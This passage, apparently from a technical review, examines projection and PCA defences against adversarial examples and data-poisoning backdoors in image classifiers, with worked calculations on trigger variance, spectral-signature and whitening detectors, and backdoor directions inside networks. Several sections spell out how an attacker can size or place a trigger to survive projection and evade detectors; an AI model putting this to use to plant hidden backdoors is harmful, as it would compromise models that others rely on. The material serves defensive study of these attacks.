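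Li, Cheng and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of ordinary networks to "gradient leaking", meaning that most of the gradient points away from the main directions of the data. Their figures suggest that the effect is less dramatic than this. In the ordinary DenseNet, the first 300 components held 4% of the gradient's energy, the next 500 held 23%, and the remaining 2,272 held 73%. A random direction would have 10%, 16% and 74%. The network was unusually sensitive along the middle components, where Mouton also found the most sensitivity, and about average along the last 2,272.

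Those shares nevertheless explain much of the benefit. If a network lost the part of its gradient beyond the 800th component and nothing else changed, the shortest perturbation would grow by a factor of 1/√0.273, or 1.9, close to the measured 1.8. With only the first 300 components kept, the same calculation gives 5.0, but the measured factor was 2.8, presumably because the retrained network relied more heavily on the remaining components.

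The gradient's share in the leading components was highest after the first pass through the training data and then declined. The networks seem to have used finer patterns more as training went on, which fits the feature account better than the idea that the sensitivity was left over from initialisation. A fully connected network might not benefit from this defence in the same way, because training on projected images would not change its initial weights in the discarded directions.

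### Using the projection to certify robustness

A defence that survives one attack may fail against a better one. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, instead used projection to strengthen a guarantee that covers all attacks up to a given length. They built on randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. No perturbation shorter than

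(σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the result. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, this radius is 1.28σ. In practice the defender estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to classify. In n dimensions, the noise has length about σ√n. If the classifier first projects the noisy image onto r components, the remaining noise has length about σ√r, so σ could be √(n/r) times as large for the same disturbance. Awasthi and colleagues kept 200 of the 1,024 components in each colour channel, which would allow σ to be up to 2.3 times as large.

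On CIFAR-10, they compared networks that correctly classified and certified at least 35% of test images at a radius of 1.0. Among these, clean accuracy was about 50% with the earlier smoothing method and about 65% with theirs. At very small radii the earlier method did better, because the projection reduces accuracy somewhat. This is the best evidence for the defenders, since the guarantee covers attacks within the retained components. But the protection there comes from the noise, and the projection only lets the network tolerate more of it.

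### Attacks within the retained components

Carlini and Wagner tested the pipeline of Bhagoji and colleagues without added noise. They trained 26 fully connected networks on MNIST, using between 9 and 784 components, and ran targeted L2 attacks on the complete system. The network with 25 components was the hardest to fool. Fooling it took perturbations nearly three times as large as those needed for the network with all 784, and its accuracy was still at least 97%.

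They do not deny this improvement, but they object that an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate, at 99.5%, and harder to fool than the best of the projected networks. To compare networks of the same type, they then mapped the projected images back to pixels and trained a convolutional network on these reconstructions. With 25 or more components its accuracy was 99%, but it was no more robust than a convolutional network trained on the original images. Bhagoji and colleagues similarly found that their defence gave only a marginal improvement on a convolutional MNIST network.

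The architecture probably matters because a fully connected network can keep random initial weights in the directions MNIST doesn't use, and a projection removes their effect. The convolutional MNIST network that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured already had little sensitivity along fine patterns, so deleting those patterns would remove little that an attacker could use. Their CIFAR-10 network was more evenly sensitive, which may be why Li, Cheng and colleagues found a benefit for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

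*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) objects more generally that classification needs detailed information that heavy dimensionality reduction destroys. This objection is strongest when the defender keeps very few components. On CIFAR-10, projecting onto 800 components lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while projecting onto 300 lowered it by about five.

### Limits on length and limits per pixel

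The benefit of a projection also depends on how researchers limit the attacker. If each of d pixel values may change by at most η, the perturbation's L2 norm can reach η√d. With the common CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, that maximum is 1.74, more than three times the common L2 limit of 0.5.

How much of this length remains after projection depends on the pattern of signs. Raising every value by η gives a smooth perturbation, and projection keeps nearly all of it because the leading components of photographs are also smooth. A perturbation with random signs typically keeps 23% of its length when projected onto 40 of 784 components. An L∞ attacker who ignores the projection may therefore lose most of the perturbation, but one who knows the retained components can choose signs to match them.

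Awasthi and colleagues calculated how much of a perturbation can survive projection onto r components. If each of the d input values can change by at most η, the maximum length of the surviving part is between η√r and η√d. This maximum equals η times the largest sum of absolute entries of any unit vector in the retained subspace. A defender should therefore prefer components that each involve few coordinates, which Awasthi and colleagues looked for using sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the factor multiplying η from 55.4 to 30.2, close to the minimum of 24.5 for 600 components. However, they applied the limit to the strengths of wave patterns in the image, not to its pixels. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) has since proposed sparse PCA as a defence in its own right.

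Projection can protect a classifier more against attacks with a per-pixel (L∞) limit than against attacks with an L2 limit. In Bhagoji and colleagues' tests on the MNIST network, projection increased the size of a one-step attack needed for 60% success by a factor of 2.2 in the L∞ norm but only 1.5 in the L2 norm. Small weights on many pixels may be the reason. For a linear classifier, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to η can shift the score by η times the sum of the absolute weights, whereas an L2 attacker's maximum shift is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose 384 central pixels have a weight of 1 and 400 border pixels have a weight of 0.3. Deleting the border weights reduces the L∞ attacker's maximum shift by 24% and the L2 attacker's by only 4%.

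When Al-Najjar and Megyeri adversarially trained their networks against L∞ attacks, PCA still improved robustness in the L1 and L2 norms but made little difference in the L∞ norm, where the training had already provided protection.

### Tests by current standards

The robustness figures from 2017 to 2022 are now mainly of historical interest because evaluation standards have risen. The appendix to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the main requirements as adaptive attacks, a range of attacks, and checks that each one has converged. The paper uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the last uses random search without gradients. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduces nearly every model without robustness training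 to below 10% accuracy.

None of the projection studies from that period reports results with AutoAttack, and one of them shows how much a defence's robustness can be overestimated when an attack is stopped too early. Li, Cheng and colleagues trained a network on images projected onto 500 components, using a modified training loss. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.5% after ten steps of PGD but 24.9% after fifty. The accuracy of a conventional adversarially trained network fell only from 50.5% to 48.9%. Projection still helped, since a network trained with the same loss but without projection had 9.2% accuracy after fifty steps, but the projected network's accuracy might have fallen further under a longer attack.

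*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) tests networks with PCA built into the first layer, so that the attacker knew of it, against a 40-step PGD attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In adversarially trained networks, PCA was associated with a marked drop in both clean and robust accuracy. This conflicts with Al-Najjar and Megyeri, who used a different architecture and found L∞ robustness roughly unchanged. The 2025 paper suggests, as an explanation, that PCA minimises the distance from points to a plane while adversarial training increases it. This is unconvincing because PCA minimises the distance to a plane fitted to the data, while robustness depends on the distance to the decision boundary.

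Both results come from small greyscale images. There seems to be no recent test of projection alone on large colour photographs under a full set of adaptive attacks.

### Compressing the model instead of the input

In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) found that networks became more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations when trained to rely on fewer directions. They made the networks' weights, rather than their inputs, easier to compress. Training concentrated a layer's strength in a few neurons or singular values, so that an engineer could remove the rest with little loss.

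Suppose a layer has 100 singular values, each equal to 1. Their squares sum to 100, and the layer does not amplify any input perturbation. If training keeps the same sum but concentrates it in four singular values, each becomes 5. The layer then ignores 96 directions and amplifies perturbations along the other four fivefold. An attacker who finds those four gains much more from the amplification than he loses from the 96 ignored directions.

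Barsbey and colleagues found that stronger compression lowered accuracy under attack in an MNIST network whose total weight they held fixed. The perturbations also lined up more closely with the leading singular directions, as the explanation predicts. They found the same loss of robustness in convolutional networks and transformers when they attacked them with an automatically tuned form of PGD. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but did not remove the effect. Compression also made the networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations, whereas scaling up the weights did not.

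This does not show that projecting the input makes a classifier fragile, because a projection never lengthens a perturbation, and Barsbey and colleagues ranked directions by the strength of the weights, not by the variance of the data. But the first layer of a projected network can respond to at most k input directions, and training can still make it respond very strongly to them. Training may have compensated in this way on CIFAR-10, since the gain from keeping 300 components instead of 800 was much smaller than the lost gradient alone would give.

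### When poisoned images help to choose the components

Backdoors raise a separate problem because the attacker can influence the projection. A defender who fits PCA to the poisoned training set instead of trusted clean images may keep the trigger's direction.

Let the trigger αv lie along a principal component v of the clean data, with variance s². Each training image carries the trigger with probability ρ, a share of the whole set. Its coefficient along v is then v·x + bα, where b is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 otherwise. The variance of b is ρ(1 − ρ). If the choice of images is unrelated to v·x, the two variances add, and the variance along v becomes

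s² + ρ(1 − ρ)α².

The variances of the other components stay the same. If λ_k is the variance of the last component that the defender would keep on clean data, the trigger's direction enters the retained set when

α > √((λ_k − s²) / (ρ(1 − ρ))).

Poisoning only one class adds another term that links v to the difference between the class means. This can tilt the leading components slightly towards v, so a little of the trigger may remain even below the threshold.

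Interpolating between published figures for CIFAR-10 gives a cut-off variance of roughly 0.03 at 300 components and 0.003 at 800, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 components hold 95% of the variance, and Li, Cheng and colleagues found that 300 hold 96.9% and 800 hold 99.4%. The total variance is about 200. The table assumes that the clean variance along the trigger is negligible.

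| Poison fraction, whole set | Variance added by a trigger of strength 0.5 | Strength needed to enter the first 300 components | Strength needed to enter the first 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.012 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | 0.00025 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 0.000025 | 17 | 5.5 |

Flynn and colleagues used a trigger of strength 0.5 in their sweep of principal components. At a poison fraction of 5%, this trigger would enter the first 800 components but not the first 300. At 1%, it would enter neither.

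Triggers just strong enough to work are even less likely to be kept by the projection, because their strength is proportional to s. The triggers of Tanay and colleagues were about 7.7 standard deviations long, if the clean coefficients were Gaussian. Poisoning 1% of the images with such a trigger raises the variance along it by 59%, and poisoning 0.1% raises it by 6%. In the linear model of Seddik and Seddik, the required strength grows as 1/√ρ, so the added variance hardly depends on ρ. With two equal classes and the values used earlier for a 90% success rate, the added variance is about 3 times s². For the neuron with a learned feature, it is 0.18 times s² when the attacker poisons 1% of one class. Even a projection fitted to poisoned data would therefore remove the trigger, unless the direction was already close to the cut-off. No published experiment seems to test this prediction on images.

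An attacker who knows k can get around the projection by making the trigger strong enough that PCA retains its direction, or by placing the trigger along a component that the defender will keep anyway. Suppose the attacker poisons 1% of one of two equal classes and the cut-off variance is 0.03. A trigger in a direction with almost no clean variance needs a strength of about 2.5 to be retained. A trigger along the last retained component needs a strength of about 4.3 against the linear classifier but only 1.0 against the neuron with a learned feature. Against a model that learns features, the attacker can therefore use a weaker trigger by placing it along a retained component, and fitting PCA to trusted images does not prevent this.

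Ordinary patches need neither method, because they are not confined to the last components. Projecting onto 300 of 3,072 components keeps about 31% of the length of a random pattern, and probably a larger share for a patch of uniform colour. A conspicuous patch can therefore lose most of its length and still be strong enough for the classifier to learn.

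## What a detector working on reduced data can miss

A projection that helps protect a classifier can hide an attack from a detector. Many detectors still reduce the data first, because anomalies are hard to find among thousands of coordinates. The anomalies they catch then depend on which directions the reduction keeps.

### The same trigger in two directions

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger of strength 0.5 to an image. The trigger moves the image by 0.1 standard deviations along a direction in which clean images have a standard deviation of 5, and by 10 standard deviations along a direction in which they have a standard deviation of 0.05. A detector with a threshold of three standard deviations flags 0.27% of clean images, 0.28% of images with the trigger in the high-variance direction, and practically all images with the trigger in the low-variance direction.

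A detector that keeps only the leading components discards the low-variance direction in which a trigger would be easiest to catch, so it misses that trigger. The trigger is also hard to detect from the length of the residual, the part of the image that the projection discards, because most of that length comes from the highest-variance discarded directions. In the CIFAR-10 figures given earlier, the residual after 300 components has an average squared length of about 6, and a trigger of strength 0.5 adds only 0.25.

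Whitening corrects for this by measuring every coordinate in standard deviations, but the squared distance from the centre then includes chance fluctuations from all of them. For Gaussian data in 3,072 dimensions, this squared distance averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. A trigger that shifts an image by ten standard deviations adds 100 on average. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, the detector catches 15% of the triggered ones. If it sums only the last 100 whitened components, and the trigger lies among them, it catches nearly all of the triggered images.

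### What a stronger trigger gains and reveals

In Seddik and Seddik's model, whether a trigger unrelated to the class signal succeeds depends on its length in standard deviations. A whitening detector measures the same length. The table uses their approximate formulas for small poison fractions and assumes that the attacker poisons 1% of one class and that clean accuracy is 93%. The detection rates assume Gaussian data in 3,072 dimensions and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

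| Trigger length (standard deviations) | Attack success, linear classifier | Attack success, neuron with a learned feature | Caught by whitening all components | Caught by whitening the last 100 | Caught if the defender knows the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 19% | 1% | 5% | 75% |
| 6 | 17% | 90% | 3% | 49% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 39% | 98% | 15% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 25 | 90% | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

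A trigger must be six standard deviations in size to succeed 90% of the time against the neuron with a learned feature, and a detector that whitens all directions would flag only 3% of inputs with a trigger that size. Increasing the size beyond ten standard deviations barely raises the success rate, which levels off at Φ((1 + S²)/S), or 98.5% in this example, but continues to make the trigger easier to detect.

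The trade-off changes if training penalises large weights. In the linear model of Flynn and colleagues, the required trigger strength is then proportional to √(λ + s²), where s is the standard deviation along the trigger's direction. With λ = 0.1, moving the trigger from a direction with s = 1 to one with s = 0.05 lets the attacker cut its strength by 69%. But the trigger becomes six times as long when measured in standard deviations, which makes the fainter pattern easier to find by whitening.

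### Detectors that use the last components

Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, built a detector that uses the principal components most systems discard. It represents each image by its coefficients on the last 32 principal components of clean training images.

Their argument compares the variances of clean and perturbed images along a component. Let the clean variance be s². If a perturbation δ is independent of the image, the perturbed variance is at most s² + ‖δ‖², so the ratio of perturbed to clean variance can reach 1 + ‖δ‖²/s², which grows as s² shrinks. For example, a perturbation that changes every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255 and spreads evenly over the components shifts an image by 0.031 along each. If the sign of each shift is random, the variance rises by 0.004% where the clean standard deviation is 5, but becomes almost 11 times as large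 where it is 0.01.

Cheng and colleagues added 13 numbers that describe how sharply the classifier's loss curves around the image and around its intermediate activations. They fitted an anomaly detector to these measurements using only clean images. The table gives results for a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10. Each score is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more anomalous than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

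| Attack | First 32 components | Last 32 components and curvature |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, limit 8/255 | 0.501 | 1.000 |
| Fast gradient sign, limit 8/255 | 0.498 | 0.999 |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 0.500 | 0.943 |
| DeepFool | 0.501 | 0.846 |
| One pixel | 0.500 | 0.825 |
| AutoAttack, limit 0.3 | 0.501 | 0.989 |
| Average of all eight attacks | 0.500 | 0.949 |

The detector using the leading components did no better than guessing. The detector using only the last components scored 0.885 and the one using only curvature scored 0.860, so combining the two helped. The lower score for DeepFool fits the variance argument, since its perturbations are short. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack is easy to detect because a combination of attacks leaves more traces. A simpler explanation is that they allowed it to change each pixel value by up to 77 levels out of 255.

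These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Cheng and colleagues searched over detector settings and reported the best. The average score fell to 0.867 when they added harmless Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the clean test images. They did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. Only the curvature measurements could help detect Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples that leave the last components unchanged.

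*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (Yadav, Mundra and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that computes a test image's coefficients on all 3,072 components, adds Gaussian noise to the last 1,000, and converts the result back into an image. If the classifier gives this noisy copy a different label, the detector flags the original as adversarial. Otherwise it tries another noisy copy, up to a fixed number. The method exploits the tendency of many attacks to stop just past a decision boundary.

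With up to five copies on CIFAR-10, the method flagged 96% of images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack, 55% of those altered by PGD and 50% of those altered by the fast gradient sign attack. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of clean images. With up to 25 copies, the detection rates rose to 100%, 75% and 75%, and the share of clean images flagged rose to 1.9%. Differences of a few points mean little, because Yadav and colleagues report two sets of results for the same settings that disagree by up to six points.

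A faster version stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough and needs about two copies per image on average, compared with 13 to 16. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, it caught 98% of the images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 84% of those made with PGD. But Yadav and colleagues tuned its thresholds on a training set that was half adversarial, so it depends more on knowing the attacks in advance.

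The method does not measure whether an image's last coefficients are unusual. Judging by the lower rates for PGD, it is probably weaker against attacks that go well past the boundary. A backdoored image that the network classifies with high confidence could go undetected for the same reason. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may not push an image in the right direction. They did not compare noise on the last components with noise of the same size on other components, so it is unclear whether the choice of components matters.

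### Filtering the training set by its largest feature direction

A defender who has the training data can look for a group of poisoned examples instead of judging one input at a time. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) does this with a network's learned features.

They first train a network on the suspect data. For all examples with a given label, they record the activations R(x) in a late layer and subtract the average, R̄. They then find the direction v along which these centred activations vary most, called the top singular vector, and give each example the score

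((R(x) − R̄)·v)².

If the defender believes that at most n examples with that label are poisoned, the filter removes the 1.5n with the highest scores. The defender repeats this for every label, then trains a new network from scratch on the remaining examples.

On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images, or 5% of one label's images, were enough to make a ResNet misclassify about 90% of triggered test images. In many experiments the filter removed all the poisoned images. Tran and colleagues report that after retraining, the misclassification rate on triggered images was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The filter works because the poison mainly raises the largest singular value of the activations. Adding poisoned car pictures to the cats raised that value from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second largest only from 892 to 1,031. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*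 (2025) applies the same procedure to models of source code. Every attack configuration it tested reached 100% success, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

The procedure did not work on raw pixels, because a trigger in a low-variance direction adds too little variance there. By the formula given earlier, a trigger in 5% of a label's images would need a strength of about 23 to exceed the variance of a pixel direction with a standard deviation of 5.

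A trained network can change this ranking, because training amplifies a pattern that predicts the label. Suppose a layer multiplies the narrow direction by 40, as the edited SVHN layer of Tanay and colleagues did, and shrinks the wide one from a standard deviation of 5 to 3. Along the narrow direction, clean images then have a standard deviation of 2, and the trigger moves an image by 20. If 5% of the images are poisoned, the variance there is 4 + 19 = 23, compared with 9 along the wide direction. The trigger is still ten standard deviations long, because an invertible linear map does not change a Mahalanobis norm, but it now accounts for most of the variance in the largest component instead of in one of the smallest.

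### When the poison is not in the largest direction

Tran and colleagues prove that the top singular vector separates clean from poisoned examples if the squared distance between the two groups' mean features is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the share of one label's examples that carry the trigger, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the clean and the poisoned features in every direction. Because σ² must cover the direction of greatest variance, the guarantee requires a large shift between the means even when clean features hardly vary in the trigger's direction.

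Suppose clean features have variance 9 along one axis and 1 along another, and 5% of the examples are poisoned and shifted by 5 along the second axis. The guarantee would hold only for a shift of at least 33. The poison raises the variance along the second axis to only 2.2, so the top singular vector still points along the first axis, which carries no information about the poison. Removing the 7.5% of examples with the highest scores would therefore remove only about 7.5% of the poisoned ones.

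*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports an even worse result for an attack whose poisoned images are correctly labelled and don't show the trigger. The target class contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones, and in the best case it found almost half of them. Picking 135 images at random would find about 17. The poisoned images lay among the ordinary ones in feature space, apparently close to the centre of the class.

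Clustering has a similar problem when it is run on reduced data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) takes the last hidden layer's activations for each label, reduces their dimension, and divides them into two groups with k-means, which minimises the squared distances from points to their group's centre. The method relies on a network assigning clean and triggered images to the target class for different reasons. In the paper's plots, the two groups are visible in the first three principal components. Of the four clustering methods tested, including DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, k-means was the most effective in speed and accuracy.

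K-means always produces two groups, so the defender needs a further test to tell whether either one is poisoned. In the two-axis example, splitting the clean data down the middle of the wide axis would reduce the average squared distance by 5.7, while separating the poison would reduce it by only 1.2. K-means would therefore split the clean data instead of separating the poison. If the defender had first kept only the wide axis, no clustering method could find the poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean features do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues did detect single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, so the outcome depends on the method and the network as well as the trigger.

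SPECTRE, a filter that Hayase and colleagues proposed in 2021, whitens the features before looking for an unusual direction. If the defender computes the covariance used for whitening from all the examples, it includes the variance that the poison added. Whitening then makes the variance exactly 1 in every direction, which removes the signal. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance, designed to be little affected by a small group of unusual examples.

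In the two-axis example, whitening with the clean covariance gives a variance of 1 along the first axis and 2.2 along the second, so the top direction now aligns with the poison. Discarding the 7.5% of examples with the highest scores would remove about 99% of the poisoned ones.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) independently tested SPECTRE on training sets that an algorithm had condensed into a small number of synthetic images, using an attack that updates its trigger during condensation. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean examples on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, another image collection, its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the testers had specified which class to examine. Condensed datasets are unusual, and estimating a covariance from so few examples may be difficult, so these results do not show how SPECTRE performs on ordinary training sets.

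### Low variance among the poisoned images

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) looks for low variance within the group of poisoned images. A fixed patch makes the same pixels look alike in every poisoned image, so these pixels vary little within that group, even if they vary a lot in clean data.

To find that group, they train very small networks, with one or two convolutional layers, which learn a simple trigger easily but classify ordinary images poorly. For each label, they take the 20 images the network classifies most confidently. They then run a statistical test on the most influential pixel to decide whether the label is suspicious. If it is, they extract the pixels that strongly influence the prediction and vary little among the 20 images. They paste this pattern onto other images to check that it changes the label, train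 a detector to recognise it, and use the detector to find the remaining poisoned images.

They poisoned 10% of the whole training set, using opaque triggers and triggers blended into the image. The target class was either the same for all triggered images or the one after each image's true class. The table compares the method with two existing filters that also need some clean images. Scores are F1 percentages, which are high only if a filter finds most poisoned images and raises few false alarms.

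| Target and trigger | Dataset | Variance-based | SCAn | AGPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class, opaque | CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 91.6 |
| One class, opaque | Tiny ImageNet | 99.0 | 97.4 | 73.9 |
| One class, 10% opacity | CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 92.8 | 90.4 |
| One class, 10% opacity | Tiny ImageNet | 83.1 | 75.8 | 65.0 |
| Every class, opaque | CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 0 | 84.9 |
| Every class, opaque | Tiny ImageNet | 66.5 | 0 | 33.9 |
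| Every class, 10% opacity | CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 0 | 70.7 |
| Every class, 10% opacity | Tiny ImageNet | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |

The drop for faint triggers occurs because they leave most of the pixel variance intact. An opaque patch reduces the variance of its pixels to zero, but blending at 10% opacity leaves 81% of it. A trigger αv that the attacker adds to the image leaves all of it, because adding the same vector to every image does not change how much the images differ. This method's variance step would therefore not detect a trigger added along one of the last principal components. Aseervatham and colleagues did not test such a trigger.

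### Backdoor directions inside a network

Filters that look for one direction in feature space rely on the network representing its backdoor roughly as a single direction. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on published backdoored models. At each layer, they subtracted the activations of clean images from those of the same images with the trigger, then averaged the differences to get a single vector r, which they call the backdoor direction.

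They then removed that direction from the weights. With r scaled to length 1, they replaced each weight matrix W that writes into the network's main activation stream with

W − rrᵀW.

The edit projects out a single direction, r, so no edited layer can add anything along it. Across 33 models whose backdoors originally worked at least 90% of the time, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. One attack on CIFAR-100, which blends a picture into the whole image, still worked after the edit. Conversely, adding r to the activations of clean images made the models classify 93.7% of them as the target class.

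A trigger can therefore be spread thinly over thousands of pixels and still depend on a single direction inside the network. But Karayalçin and colleagues needed the trigger to compute r. They also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone, by checking whether early layers contribute unusually strongly to one class's output. This worked for two stealthy attacks, one that warps the image slightly and one that reduces its colour depth, but failed for patches. They expect an attacker who controls training could evade this check.

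Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that several different input patterns can push a network along the same backdoor direction. They measured this direction in convolutional networks and moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it. Moving the features 60% as far as the real trigger does raised the average probability of the target class from 7% to about 90%.

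Next, they searched for alternative triggers by taking gradient steps that increased both the target class's score and the movement along the backdoor direction. They repeated the search after applying published defences. On CIFAR-10, a defence called BAN reduced the original trigger's success rate to 8% to 21%, but alternative triggers still succeeded on 74% to 87% of images. After another defence, NAD, the original trigger succeeded on 7% to 10% of images and the alternatives on 63% to 85%.

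Abad and colleagues conclude that such defences leave the backdoor in place, but their results do not establish this. Their search could change each pixel by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit, and a targeted attack of that size would probably also fool many ordinary networks. To settle the question, they would need to run the same search on a network that never had a backdoor, which their main results do not include. On ResNet-18 before any defence, plain targeted PGD did at least as well as their search for every combination of dataset and trigger, so following the backdoor direction gave the attacker no measurable advantage.

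They suggest that the features of clean images outside the target class vary little along the backdoor direction, although they infer this from the network's behaviour and do not report the variance. If they are right, a defender who fits principal components to those features and keeps only the leading ones could discard the backdoor direction. If the defender instead fitted the components to the features of a poisoned class, the backdoor direction might rank first.
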